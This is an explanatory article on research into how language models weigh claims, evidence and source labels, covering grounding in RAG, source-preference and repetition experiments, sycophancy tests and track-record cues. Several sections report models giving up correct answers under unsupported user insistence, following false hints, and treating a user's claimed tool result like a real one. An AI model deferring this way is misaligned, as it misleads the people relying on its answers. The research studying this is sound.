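# Can a language model separate a document's claims from the evidence for them? Grounding, provenance and source labels

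## The difference between a claim, its evidence and its source

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, how to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to summarise reports or answer questions from several web pages. A single page can contain unsupported assertions, measurements, references to other documents and a line about who wrote it. A careful reader treats a measurement differently from a boast, and a manufacturer's boast differently from the same words in a regulator's letter. Researchers have begun to study whether language models make these distinctions, and what helps them to do so.

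A model's context is the text available to it when it answers. It includes the user's question, any documents the user has attached and the standing instructions of the company that runs the assistant. Parametric knowledge is information stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can give the melting point of lead from parametric knowledge alone, but it can't report last week's board minutes unless someone puts them in the context.

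Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to fill the context automatically. A search program finds passages on the web or in a private collection that match the user's question, and places the best matches in the context before the model answers. RAG lets a model use material that is newer than its training data or was never public. But a passage can match a question closely and still be weak evidence. An advertisement for a water filter may match a question about water filters as closely as a laboratory record does.

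A model's answer is grounded when everything in it comes from the documents in the model's context.

### An example: the filter report

Suppose that a company that makes water filters publishes this (invented) report:

> Our filter removes 90% of the lead in tap water. We ran water with 50 micrograms of lead per litre through 40 units and measured what came out. A university has confirmed this result (link). Ours is the safest filter on sale.

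| Unit | Lead before (µg per litre) | Lead after (µg per litre) | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 92% |
| 2 | 50 | 6 | 88% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| … | … | … | … |
| 40 | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Mean of 40 units | 50 | 5 | 90% |

The link leads to a page on a university's website. The page repeats the 90% figure, credits it to the company and describes no measurement by anyone at the university.

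A claim is a statement that a document presents as true. The company makes three main claims: that the filter removes 90% of the lead, that a university has confirmed this, and that no safer filter is on sale. One sentence can hold several claims, and some can be true while others are false. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each sentence into single propositions before judging them. "A university has confirmed this result" would yield at least two: that a university examined the result, and that its findings agreed.

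Evidence is data, observations or records that make a claim more or less likely to be true. The table is evidence. Support is how well the evidence backs a claim. Walden and colleagues score it from −1 (the evidence refutes the claim) through 0 (it neither supports nor refutes the claim) to 1 (full support). The table supports the 90% claim well but not completely, because the company tested 40 units with one concentration of lead, while the claim about "tap water" covers many other cases, including cartridges that have been in use for three months. The report contains no evidence for "the safest filter on sale", because the company did not compare its filter with any others.

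Provenance covers who made a claim, what record it came from, and who passed it on before it reached the reader. A source label is text or metadata that names the source of a passage or rates its credibility. The words "a university has confirmed" act as a misleading source label, because the figure on the university's page came from the company. A figure's evidence lineage is the path from the original record to the report that the reader sees. In this example, the company's sentence and the university's page both trace back to the same table.

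A claim's provenance is where it came from, and its support is the evidence that it is true. Knowing that the company wrote the word "safest" establishes that claim's provenance but adds no evidence for it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a survey of how people guard against being misinformed, uses a seashell to explain the difference between showing and telling. If someone takes a shell out of her pocket, others can believe in it because they have seen it, but if she only mentions the shell, they have to rely on her word. The filter table falls between showing and telling, because a reader can see the numbers and average them but still has to take the company's word that anybody measured them.

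### Grounded answers to unsupported claims

A user who gives the filter report to an assistant and asks about the product might receive any of the answers below.

| Answer | Grounded in the report? | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "In the company's test of 40 units, the filter removed 90% of the lead on average." | Yes | Yes, by the table |
| "A university has confirmed the result." | Yes | No: the cited page leads back to the company |
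| "This is the safest filter on sale." | Yes | No evidence given |
| "The company calls it the safest filter on sale but compares it with no other." | Yes | Yes: the report itself bears this out |
| "You should replace the cartridge every few months." | No | The report is silent on it; the advice may still be sound |

The third answer is fully grounded because every word of it comes from the document, so a test that only compares answers with documents would pass it. Yet a user who acts on it is relying on an advertisement. The fourth answer draws on the same sentence of the report but also states who made the claim and what evidence is missing. Checking grounding alone cannot distinguish these two answers, though it does catch the fifth, which the model must have taken from parametric knowledge or made up.

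A claim can also be true but unsupported. This may be the safest filter on sale, but the company has given no evidence that it is.

The problem extends beyond advertisements to Wikipedia, which has many editors and rules about citation, and which many RAG systems use as a trusted collection. Walden and colleagues took 1,485 English Wikipedia articles about notable people and checked whether the body of each article supports the claims in its opening section, and whether the cited sources support the claims in the body. Three of the researchers first judged 160 claims by hand. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged close to 50,000 claims from opening sections and about 100,000 from article bodies. It judged that the article body did not support 19.3% of the opening claims, and that the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the body claims. For 82% of the opening claims, the link to an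 original source could not be traced because the body sentences that supported them had no citation.

The researchers could check only sources that are open on the web, so these figures leave out printed books and paywalled articles, which many biographies cite heavily and properly. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and a method that checks sentence by sentence will not link that citation to the earlier sentences. A language model did most of the judging, and it agreed with the human judges about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Unsupported claims can also be true. Many of the opening claims without support elsewhere in the article were dates and places of birth. Even with a generous allowance for these limits, a model that faithfully repeats a well-edited article will pass on a fair number of claims that the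 citations on the page do not support.

### Four abilities

To deal well with the filter report, a reader needs several abilities, and having one is no guarantee of the others.

The reader must identify where each claim comes from and what supports it. In the filter report, this means connecting the 90% claim to the table and noticing that the university's page credits the company. This is harder in longer documents. Walden and colleagues found that when a Wikipedia claim depended on two or three sentences together, those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart in the cited source. They also found that standard search methods were markedly worse at finding all of them than at finding a single supporting sentence.

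Weighing a claim means adjusting how much one believes it based on its source and evidence. A reader may know that a claim comes from the seller and still not weigh it, believing it as much as the result of an independent test.

Flagging means telling the user what is missing. If a model instead discounts the word "safest" by leaving it out of a summary, the user won't learn that the company made the claim without support, which someone deciding whether to buy the filter would want to know.

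Checking a claim takes more than reading the text, and how much a model can check depends on its tools. A model with the full table in its context can test whether the 40 values average 90%. Following the link requires web access. Finding out whether the company really ran the test, and ran it properly, requires a laboratory or at least a phone call. A model that uses neither should not write as though it had verified the result.

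Psychologists have studied the human versions of the first two abilities for decades, under separate names. Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from, for instance whether they saw an event, heard about it or imagined it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most later work uses. Johnson and Mitchell summarise it in an encyclopedia entry of the same name. They explain that a memory usually has no tag identifying its origin, so people infer the origin from features such as the amount of visual detail. The same mechanisms produce both correct and mistaken inferences. In one experiment they describe, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor and often remembered hearing that he had broken it, because they confused their own inference with what the speaker had told them.

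The comparison with a language model is loose, because text in a context can carry an explicit label, which a memory cannot, and a model can look back at the exact words. But the label may be wrong, as the university's is, and a summary can drop it. If "The company reports a 90% reduction" becomes "the filter removes 90% of lead", someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the figure came from the company. Similarly, people can use a source without remembering it. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people tend to update their beliefs based on sources they consider reliable, but do not always store the source with the belief.

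Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed by others. People can be vigilant about the source (whom to believe) or the content (what to believe). A reliable source must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. The filter company may well be competent, since it has a laboratory and 40 units to test. Its interest in selling filters casts doubt on its benevolence, more so for the word "safest" than for a table that a rival could try to reproduce. Sperber and colleagues stress that trust should vary with the topic and the circumstances, and that people often rely instead on a general impression of trustworthiness, which takes less effort to form.

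Sperber and colleagues also argue that people can understand a statement without accepting it, which is disputed. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, suggesting that people accept a statement first and reject it later. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with much ordinary trust.

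### Discrimination

A reader can look vigilant just by doubting everything. If an assistant attached the warning "this claim may lack support" to every sentence of the filter report, it would warn the user about the university and "safest", but also about the table. Because every sentence would carry the same warning, the warnings would not help the user decide what to believe.

Two rates expose this. The hit rate is the share of unsupported claims that the reader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that the reader flags. Discrimination is the ability to flag or discount weak claims more than sound ones, and the simplest measure of it is a subtraction:

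discrimination = hit rate − false-alarm rate

In a longer document with 10 unsupported claims and 30 supported ones, a reader who flags all 40 has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the difference is zero. A reader who flags nothing also scores zero. A reader who flags 8 of the unsupported claims and 3 of the supported ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a difference of 70 percentage points. If a study reported only the hit rate, the reader who flags everything would rank first.

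The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unsupported claims are. Suppose the reader that flags 80% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones checks 2,000 claims, of which 26.5% lack support, the share that Walden and colleagues found in the bodies of Wikipedia articles. It flags 424 unsupported claims and 147 supported ones, so 74% of its flags are correct. In a collection of the same size where only 5% of claims lack support, it flags 80 unsupported claims and 190 supported ones, so only 30% of its flags are correct. The reader distinguishes supported from unsupported claims equally well in both collections, but a user of the second would soon learn to ignore its flags.

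### How much a report should count

Weighing evidence requires a standard for how much a report from a given source should change a reader's beliefs. Probability theory provides one for simple cases.

Suppose that exactly one of two states, A or B, holds, and that the reader thinks them equally likely before any report arrives, so the odds of A against B are 1 to 1. A source has been right in a proportion r of its earlier reports. This record is its source history. If A holds, the source reports A with probability r. If B holds, it reports A by mistake with probability 1 − r. A report of A therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by r/(1 − r), and a report of B divides them by the same number.

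A report from a source that was right 7 times in 8 multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 7 (7/8 divided by 1/8). A report from a source that was right 4 times in 8 multiplies them by 1, which leaves them unchanged. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses these two track records in test scenarios for language models, but the odds below come from ordinary arithmetic, not the paper's scoring rule.

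| Reports | Calculation | Odds for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7/8 source reports A; a 4/8 source reports B | 7 ÷ 1 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| Two independent 7/8 sources report A | 7 × 7 | 49 to 1 | 98% |
| One record from a 7/8 source, relayed by two messengers, reports A | 7 × 1 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| A 7/8 source reports A; an independent 7/8 source reports B | 7 ÷ 7 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

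The two messengers are in the same position as the university's page. A faithful copy matches the record whether A or B is true, so once the reader has seen the record, the copy multiplies the odds by 1. A reader who takes the copy for a second test gets odds of 49 to 1 and thinks the chance of error is 1 in 50, when it is 1 in 8. If another source that is right 7 times in 8 then reports B, the correct odds are even, but the reader who counted the copy as a second test still favours A by 7 to 1.

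The calculation rests on several assumptions, and real documents break most of them.

- Only two states are possible, and they start out equally likely. The claim to be the safest filter on sale fails here. If 50 filters are on sale and nothing favours any of them, the odds that a given filter is the safest start at 1 to 49, and a report from a 7/8 source raises them only to 1 to 7.
- The source is equally accurate whichever state holds. A seller often is not. If a company would call its filter the safest whether or not it was, the two probabilities are equal and the word multiplies the odds by 1. This is the arithmetic behind the condition of benevolence.
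- The reports are independent once the true state is fixed. Two laboratories that use the same faulty instrument break this assumption even if neither copies the other.
- The past record is a good guide to the present report. Eight cases are few. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which turns 7 out of 8 into 8 out of 10 and lowers the odds from 7 to 1 to 4 to 1.

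Few documents come with a record of how often their author has been right, so neither a model nor a person should be expected to produce exact odds from the filter report. The direction of each effect still applies: a better record should count for more, a second independent test should add a lot, and a copy should add nothing.

The standard uses only the information the reader has at the time of reading. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, apply the same rule to language models. They judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct. Suppose a reader takes the company's word today that its filter is the safest on sale. If a laboratory compares every filter next year and this one comes out safest, the reader will have been right by luck. Similarly, a reader with good grounds for putting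 the odds of A over B at 7 to 1 should still expect B to be true about one time in eight.

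## Experiments that change only who is named as the source

To measure how much a source actually affects a language model's answers, researchers hold a claim fixed and change only the name attached to it. For example, a tester could give a model the sentence "the filter removes 90% of the lead" twice, attributing it once to the manufacturer and once to a city laboratory, and ask each time whether the filter works. Only the attribution differs between the prompts, so it must be the cause of any consistent difference between the answers. Ordinary documents don't allow this inference, because a government agency and an anonymous user also write in different styles and about different things.

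Parametric knowledge can spoil the comparison, because a model that learned the answer in training may give it regardless of which source is named. Some researchers avoid this by inventing the facts, and others first record what the model answers without any hint.

### Two records of an invented person

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one attribute at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. One pair consists of two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim. They agree on her height, job and eye colour, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The prompt can attribute the tables to two fictitious sources, one to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other to a social media account with a random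 name. The model has to give Kim's date of birth by answering A or B.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Instead of letting a model write an answer, they read off the probability it gave to each letter. Many models favour a table because of its position in the prompt, so every pair appeared in both orders. The measure is a subtraction:

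source preference = P(A) with sources named − P(A) without sources

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when A comes from the registry and B from the social media account. Its preference for the registry is then 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any effect of the date itself. Schuster and colleagues average the result over all pairs. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability, and they say they do not want to attribute attitudes to a model.

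All 13 models shifted towards a table with a named source when the other table was labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals, with named people and social media users ranked about equally. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference for larger figures disappeared, so the size of the numbers alone did not explain it. A source's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

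The ranking held under several changes of wording. But when the researchers stopped mentioning sources in the instruction and dropped the phrase "No source available", naming a source helped less, and naming an individual no longer helped consistently. Part of the effect therefore depends on a prompt that draws attention to sources.

The ranking is sensible for a date of birth, since a civil registry is a better authority than a stranger online. The researchers also matched the type of agency to the type of entity, so the government source had a plausible reason to hold the record. It is unknown whether the same models would rank an agency below a specialist on a technical question, as people sometimes do. In a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss that Schuster and colleagues cite, for example, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet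 newspaper *Pravda*.

### What models say about sources and what they do

The preference a model states between sources does not always match the one it acts on. Schuster and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two sources is more credible, without showing them the conflicting tables. They compared the replies with the models' choices between tables for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but more strongly. In 38 cases, about one in five, it stated the opposite preference. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only models that favoured young people over old people when choosing between tables, and both reversed this when asked directly.

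The models agreed with one another more when asked directly about sources than when choosing between conflicting documents. This may be because a direct question brings out the conventional opinion about a source, which all of them encountered in training. Whatever the reason, a model's answers to a questionnaire do not reliably predict which source it will favor when two documents conflict.

The models also rarely declined to choose. Without sources, the two tables about Sarah Kim are equally plausible, so the prompt doesn't establish her date of birth. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 4%, with or without sources. The largest OLMo-2 model (32 billion parameters) gave it 0.2%. Only two models gave it more than 50%: Qwen2.5-32B without sources (59.4%) and Qwen2.5-14B with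 them (55.9%). Adding sources changed these figures little in most models and in no consistent direction. The ranking of sources was the same as before in 11 of the 13 models, so the ranking is not just a result of forcing a choice.

### Repetition outweighs the source

By the arithmetic in the previous section, a copy of a report should add nothing to the evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting one government table against social media accounts in three ways. They measured how far the models' preference moved from a baseline with one table on each side.

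| Social media side of the conflict | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One account's table, shown twice | 30.04 |
| Two accounts, each with its own identical table | 33.90 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.17 |

Every model favoured social media over the government when the prompt showed one account's table twice, though the second copy added no information. Two accounts that agreed had almost the same effect when each had its own table. When the researchers instead named both accounts above a single table, which removed only the repeated text, the models kept to the government's version. So most of the models' apparent deference to a majority is a response to repeated text.

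An ideal reader would do the opposite, because a second account might be a second witness, while a second copy from the same account cannot be. Even with two accounts, one may have copied the other. Most models also preferred an unattributed table shown twice to an attributed table shown once. Their preference for the repeated table was stronger when neither table had a source, which suggests that source labels somewhat reduce the effect of repetition.

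People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They judge a statement to be more accurate when they have seen it before, even if it came from a poor source. A RAG system searching for the water filter could retrieve the company's press release from five websites. A model that behaves like these 13 would then lean towards the press release over a single laboratory report that contradicts it.

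### Two attempts to reduce the effect

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each option, to assess how credible those sources were, and not to let repetition influence the choice. This moved all the model families back towards their original rankings, but in most cases not far enough to restore them, with the largest Llama model the exception. The instruction worked better against a repeated account than against two accounts with a table each.

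The researchers then tried training, on Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They used distillation, a method in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). The teacher was the original model, which they left unchanged. The student was the same model with 16 million extra trainable parameters. Each training example came in two versions, a plain prompt with one table per source and a repeated prompt with one of the tables shown twice. Training minimised this loss:

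loss = λ × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, which is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's answers to plain prompts close to the original model's. The second term pushes the student to answer a repeated prompt as the teacher answers the plain one, in other words as if the extra copy were not there. The paper's main text sets λ at 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first. (An appendix gives λ as 200. That would make the second weight negative and reward the student for being swayed by repetition, so 0.2 is presumably the value they used.)

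The researchers trained the student on newspapers and named people as sources, then tested it on government and social media sources that were not in its training data. They also instructed it to assess credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the instruction. When an unattributed table was compared with a government one, the shift caused by repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over no source. When government and social media sources were compared, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

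These reductions are large, but they come from one small model answering one kind of question. The researchers point out that a developer could have deleted the duplicate tables in this setting, and that real copies are harder to remove because websites paraphrase and shorten what they copy. The student has only learned to ignore exact copies. It also came to treat two accounts that each have a table more like two accounts named above one table, which is right if one account copied the other but not if both reported independently.

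### False hints from users, experts and tools

Shapira and colleagues tested four more recent models on real questions, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added one sentence in favour of a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to it. To make the sentence more persuasive, they used the wrong option that another language model picked as most plausible. The sentence could begin "I believe the answer is" or "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is". Other versions credited a friend, a textbook, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool (a program that the model calls to fetch the answer).

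The models followed false hints from every kind of source, and credible sources changed their answers far more often than the user's own belief did. The user had slightly more influence than an unnamed friend. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the professor's.

A model might agree with users to please them, so the researchers also varied who would see the reply. They told the models in some prompts that the user would see it, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models had understood who would read the reply. Much of what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, therefore seems to come from treating the user's statement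 as information.

In another version, the prompt stated how often the source had been right (20%, 50% or 90% of the time). The models followed the source more often as this figure rose, as they should, but it is harder to judge whether they moved by the right amount. A source that is right half the time gives no information when there are only two possible answers, but it does when there are ten. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, its answer multiplies the odds of the named option against any single rival by 9 (0.5 divided by 0.5/9). For a source that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 81, so a model that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of its own answer should only just keep it. Shapira and colleagues do not say that the models follow this rule, and the share of answers that change is not enough to test it without a measure of the model's initial confidence.

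In the most telling comparison, the model either called the lookup tool and received a wrong answer, or read a user's message saying that the tool had returned that answer. Most models shifted toward the wrong answer nearly as much after the user's report as after the actual tool result. The report should carry less weight, because users can misremember or lie, but an ordinary user cannot forge a tool result. So most of these models treat a source label largely as one more assertion in the text, and anyone who can write in the context can add one. The experiment tested only users' reports, so it doesn't show whether a retrieved web page with a purported tool result would have as much influence.

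A user can also sway a model by claiming to have a reason without giving one. The researchers had users push back against two small open-weight models that had answered correctly. The users either simply insisted on another answer or added a phrase such as "because the wording rules out the other choices", without saying which wording or how it ruled them out. With the phrase, Qwen2.5-7B gave up its correct answer in 72.1% of cases instead of 38.1%. Llama-3.1-8B already did so in 84.7% of cases under plain insistence, and the phrase raised this to 89.7%.

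### Less deference, less learning

A model that resists users' mistakes may be resisting all their suggestions, including correct ones. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, with hints that pointed to the correct answer. These questions made up half of the new set. The figures below show how often each Claude model adopted the suggested answer.

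| Model | User's suggestion | Credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A reader who adopted every correct suggestion and no false ones would score 50% in both columns. Sonnet 5's 98% means it accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions from credible sources. Opus 5's 27% means it rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions. Following an expert who happens to be wrong can be reasonable given the information available. Sonnet 5's rate for users is harder to defend, because they offered nothing except their belief.

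The table gives little reason to think that Opus 5 tells good sources from bad ones any better than Sonnet 5 does, although it would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone. Naming a credible source raised adoption by 6 points for Opus 5 and by 20 for Sonnet 5. Both increases are between a quarter and a third of the user's rate. When the researchers added instructions against sycophancy, the models followed both users and credible sources less. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

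To see whether the link goes deeper than behaviour, the researchers removed parts of two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to an unsupported user. For every eligible parameter, or weight, w they then estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress those replies:

pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the reply, so it rises as the reply becomes less likely. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which ℓ changes with the weight w, and multiplying it by −w estimates how much ℓ would change if the weight were set to zero. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about one weight in ten million, to zero.

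On new questions, Llama gave in to the user in 37.5% of cases, down from 57.4%, and Qwen in 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Scores on general tests of reading, knowledge and programming stayed close to the originals. But both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even though the weights were chosen without any examples of such sources. When Llama had answered wrongly and a reliable source named the correct option, the log-odds of that option rose on average by 6.14 before pruning, which multiplies the odds by about 460, and by 2.86 after pruning, a factor of about 17.

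The researchers also ran the selection in reverse, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave 70–85% overlap, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights. The pruning evidence comes from two small models, because only their developers can remove weights from GPT-5.6 or Claude. Pruning is a crude method and damaged useful updating in these models, but this does not rule out that training could separate the two behaviours.

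### The user's word against a document's

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on everyday knowledge and arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained an assertion from the user, one from a document, both, or neither, and each assertion could be right or wrong. They matched the wording so that only the attribution differed.

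They then estimated how much a correct assertion from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the arithmetic questions, the user's assertion multiplied the odds by 1.18 and the document's by 2.57. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. This preference for the document seems to come partly from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Llama models without post-training favoured the user, with a ratio of user to document influence of 1.19. The ratio was 0.85 for Llama models with post-training.

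This preference shrank when the assertions were better written. In the simple version, a template stated the answer. In the richer version, GPT-4o wrote a claim to fit the question, and the same claim appeared under both attributions. The ratio of user to document influence, which is 1 when the label makes no difference, rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on the everyday questions and from 0.84 to 0.99 on the arithmetic. Real documents are more like the richer version, so experiments with bare one-line claims may overstate how much labels matter in practice.

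Most of the models changed their answers too readily. When their original answer was wrong, they accepted a correct assertion 78–90% of the time, but when it was right, they kept it against a wrong assertion only 31–41% of the time. The assertions offered no evidence, so a model could tell correct ones from incorrect ones only by comparing them with its existing knowledge.

Li and colleagues tried to improve this by training two models further, either on plain questions or on a mixture that included right, wrong and conflicting assertions. The last column below gives a rough measure of discrimination, calculated as the share of correct assertions a model accepted minus the share of correct answers it gave up.

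| Model | Further training | Keeps a correct answer against a wrong assertion | Accepts a correct assertion after a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 25% | 86% | 11 points |
| Llama3-8B | Plain questions | 38% | 79% | 17 points |
| Llama3-8B | Mixture | 59% | 65% | 24 points |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 18% | 92% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain questions | 31% | 88% | 19 points |
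| Qwen3-8B | Mixture | 67% | 65% | 32 points |

The trade-off remains, because the models trained on the mixture accepted fewer good corrections. But they gained more in resistance than they lost in openness, so the training did more than make them reject corrections more often. The tests used the same two kinds of question as the training. The rows for plain questions also suggest that some of the gain comes from knowing the subject better. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to long documents or new kinds of source.

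### Author labels and citations

A source label can also change which document a model credits. Abolghasemi (2026) tested this in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, using a RAG system with three models that are now old: GPT-4 in its March 2023 version, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model received a question and up to ten retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer, and had to write a short reply citing the passages it used. A note after each passage gave its author as either a human or a language model.

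In the most controlled version, people had written all the passages and only the labels changed. When the passage with the answer was labelled "human" and the others "LLM", 57.4% of Llama 3's citations on one set of questions were correct. Swapping the labels lowered this to 45.7%, and lowered GPT-4's figure from 69.1% to 65.8%. All three models favoured passages labelled "human" on both sets of questions, even when the researchers replaced the word "human" with ordinary names. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the size of the effect depended on which search program chose the passages.

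Ideally, swapping the labels would have no effect here, because whether a person or a program wrote a passage has no bearing on whether it contains the answer. A civil registry, by contrast, has some authority over a date of birth. On the first set of questions, swapping the labels changed the share of correct answers by at most 2.4 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. The effect was on the citations, which more often led to the wrong page, so a user who checked only the answers would miss it.

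Human readers also respond to such labels. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged comments under different author labels, and some of the comments contained faulty arguments. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 when the label named a human author and 2.88 when it named an AI. The paper's overall conclusion is that source cues bias people's judgments of faulty arguments more than they bias language models' judgments.

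### Limits of forced choices and invented sources

Except for the citation study, these experiments on models had them pick an option. A good assistant given the two records of Sarah Kim would write that the registry gives 1987 and a social media account gives 1986, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that answer. A model that strongly favors the registry when choosing a letter might still report the disagreement when writing freely, and a model that weighs the sources well might mention only the answer it prefers. Also, a shift in probability from 0.70 to 0.90 counts as a strong preference, even though the user would see the same answer both times.

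The models in Schuster and colleagues' study also answered immediately, whereas many current systems write out their reasoning first. Reasoning can change the result, but not necessarily for the better. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3 models leaned further towards documents when they reasoned before answering (a ratio of 0.80, against 0.89 without reasoning), though a document could be as wrong as a user.

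Schuster and colleagues used invented sources to exclude whatever a model has learned about particular newspapers or agencies. But the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights has no record of past accuracy, so a model can judge it only by its type. A real newspaper has a reputation and politics, and either could strengthen or reverse the general ranking. Neither the registry nor the social media account provides any evidence, such as a birth certificate, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would believe a stranger who produced one over an official who did not.

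## Experiments that compare recognising a reliable source with relying on it

A source's track record is a better guide to its accuracy than the type of source it is. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues gave invented sources a history of earlier reports, each marked right or wrong, and then had two of the sources contradict each other. They asked 13 models which source had the better history and, in a separate request, which of the conflicting claims had better support. Most of the larger models nearly always identified the source with the better history. But when choosing between the claims, some of them ignored the histories completely, while others always chose the claim from the source with the better history.

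The researchers use the word "cue" for any fact that bears on how much to believe a report, such as its date or its source's history. Cue identification is a model's ability to state such a fact when asked. Cue influence is how much the model's decision changes when the fact changes.

### The scenario of the binder

The 500 scenarios take place in settings such as hotels, warehouses and research laboratories. One concerns a reference binder that may be in an upper or a lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Later, one observer's evidence supports the upper cabinet (claim A) and another's supports the lower (claim B). The prompt also lists eight earlier cases for each observer, in which a trusted check showed whether the report was right. One observer was right in seven cases and the other in four. Both pieces of evidence identify the object only partly. For example,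 a photograph may show half of its tag.

Each request contains the whole scenario and a single question. In one request, the model must say which observer had the higher proportion of correct reports, or that they were equal. In another, it must say which cabinet the evidence better supports at 14:00. No request includes the model's earlier answers, so the model can't use its answer about the observers as a reminder when it chooses a cabinet.

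To measure influence, the researchers exchange the two histories and leave everything else in place:

history-swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better history − share choosing B when A's source has it

A model that ignores the histories scores 0 points, and one that always sides with the better source scores 100. The table gives results for the 300 scenarios whose versions match most closely.

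| Model | Names the better source | History-swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer before and after the swap in every scenario, while GPT-6 Sol changed its answer in every one. Failing to identify the better source does not explain the low scores, because Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect was still only 0.7 points in the scenarios where it had identified that source both times. Both Qwen models in the table could also read the scenarios well enough, since they gave the right answer every time when the researchers added a trusted record of the location at 14:00.

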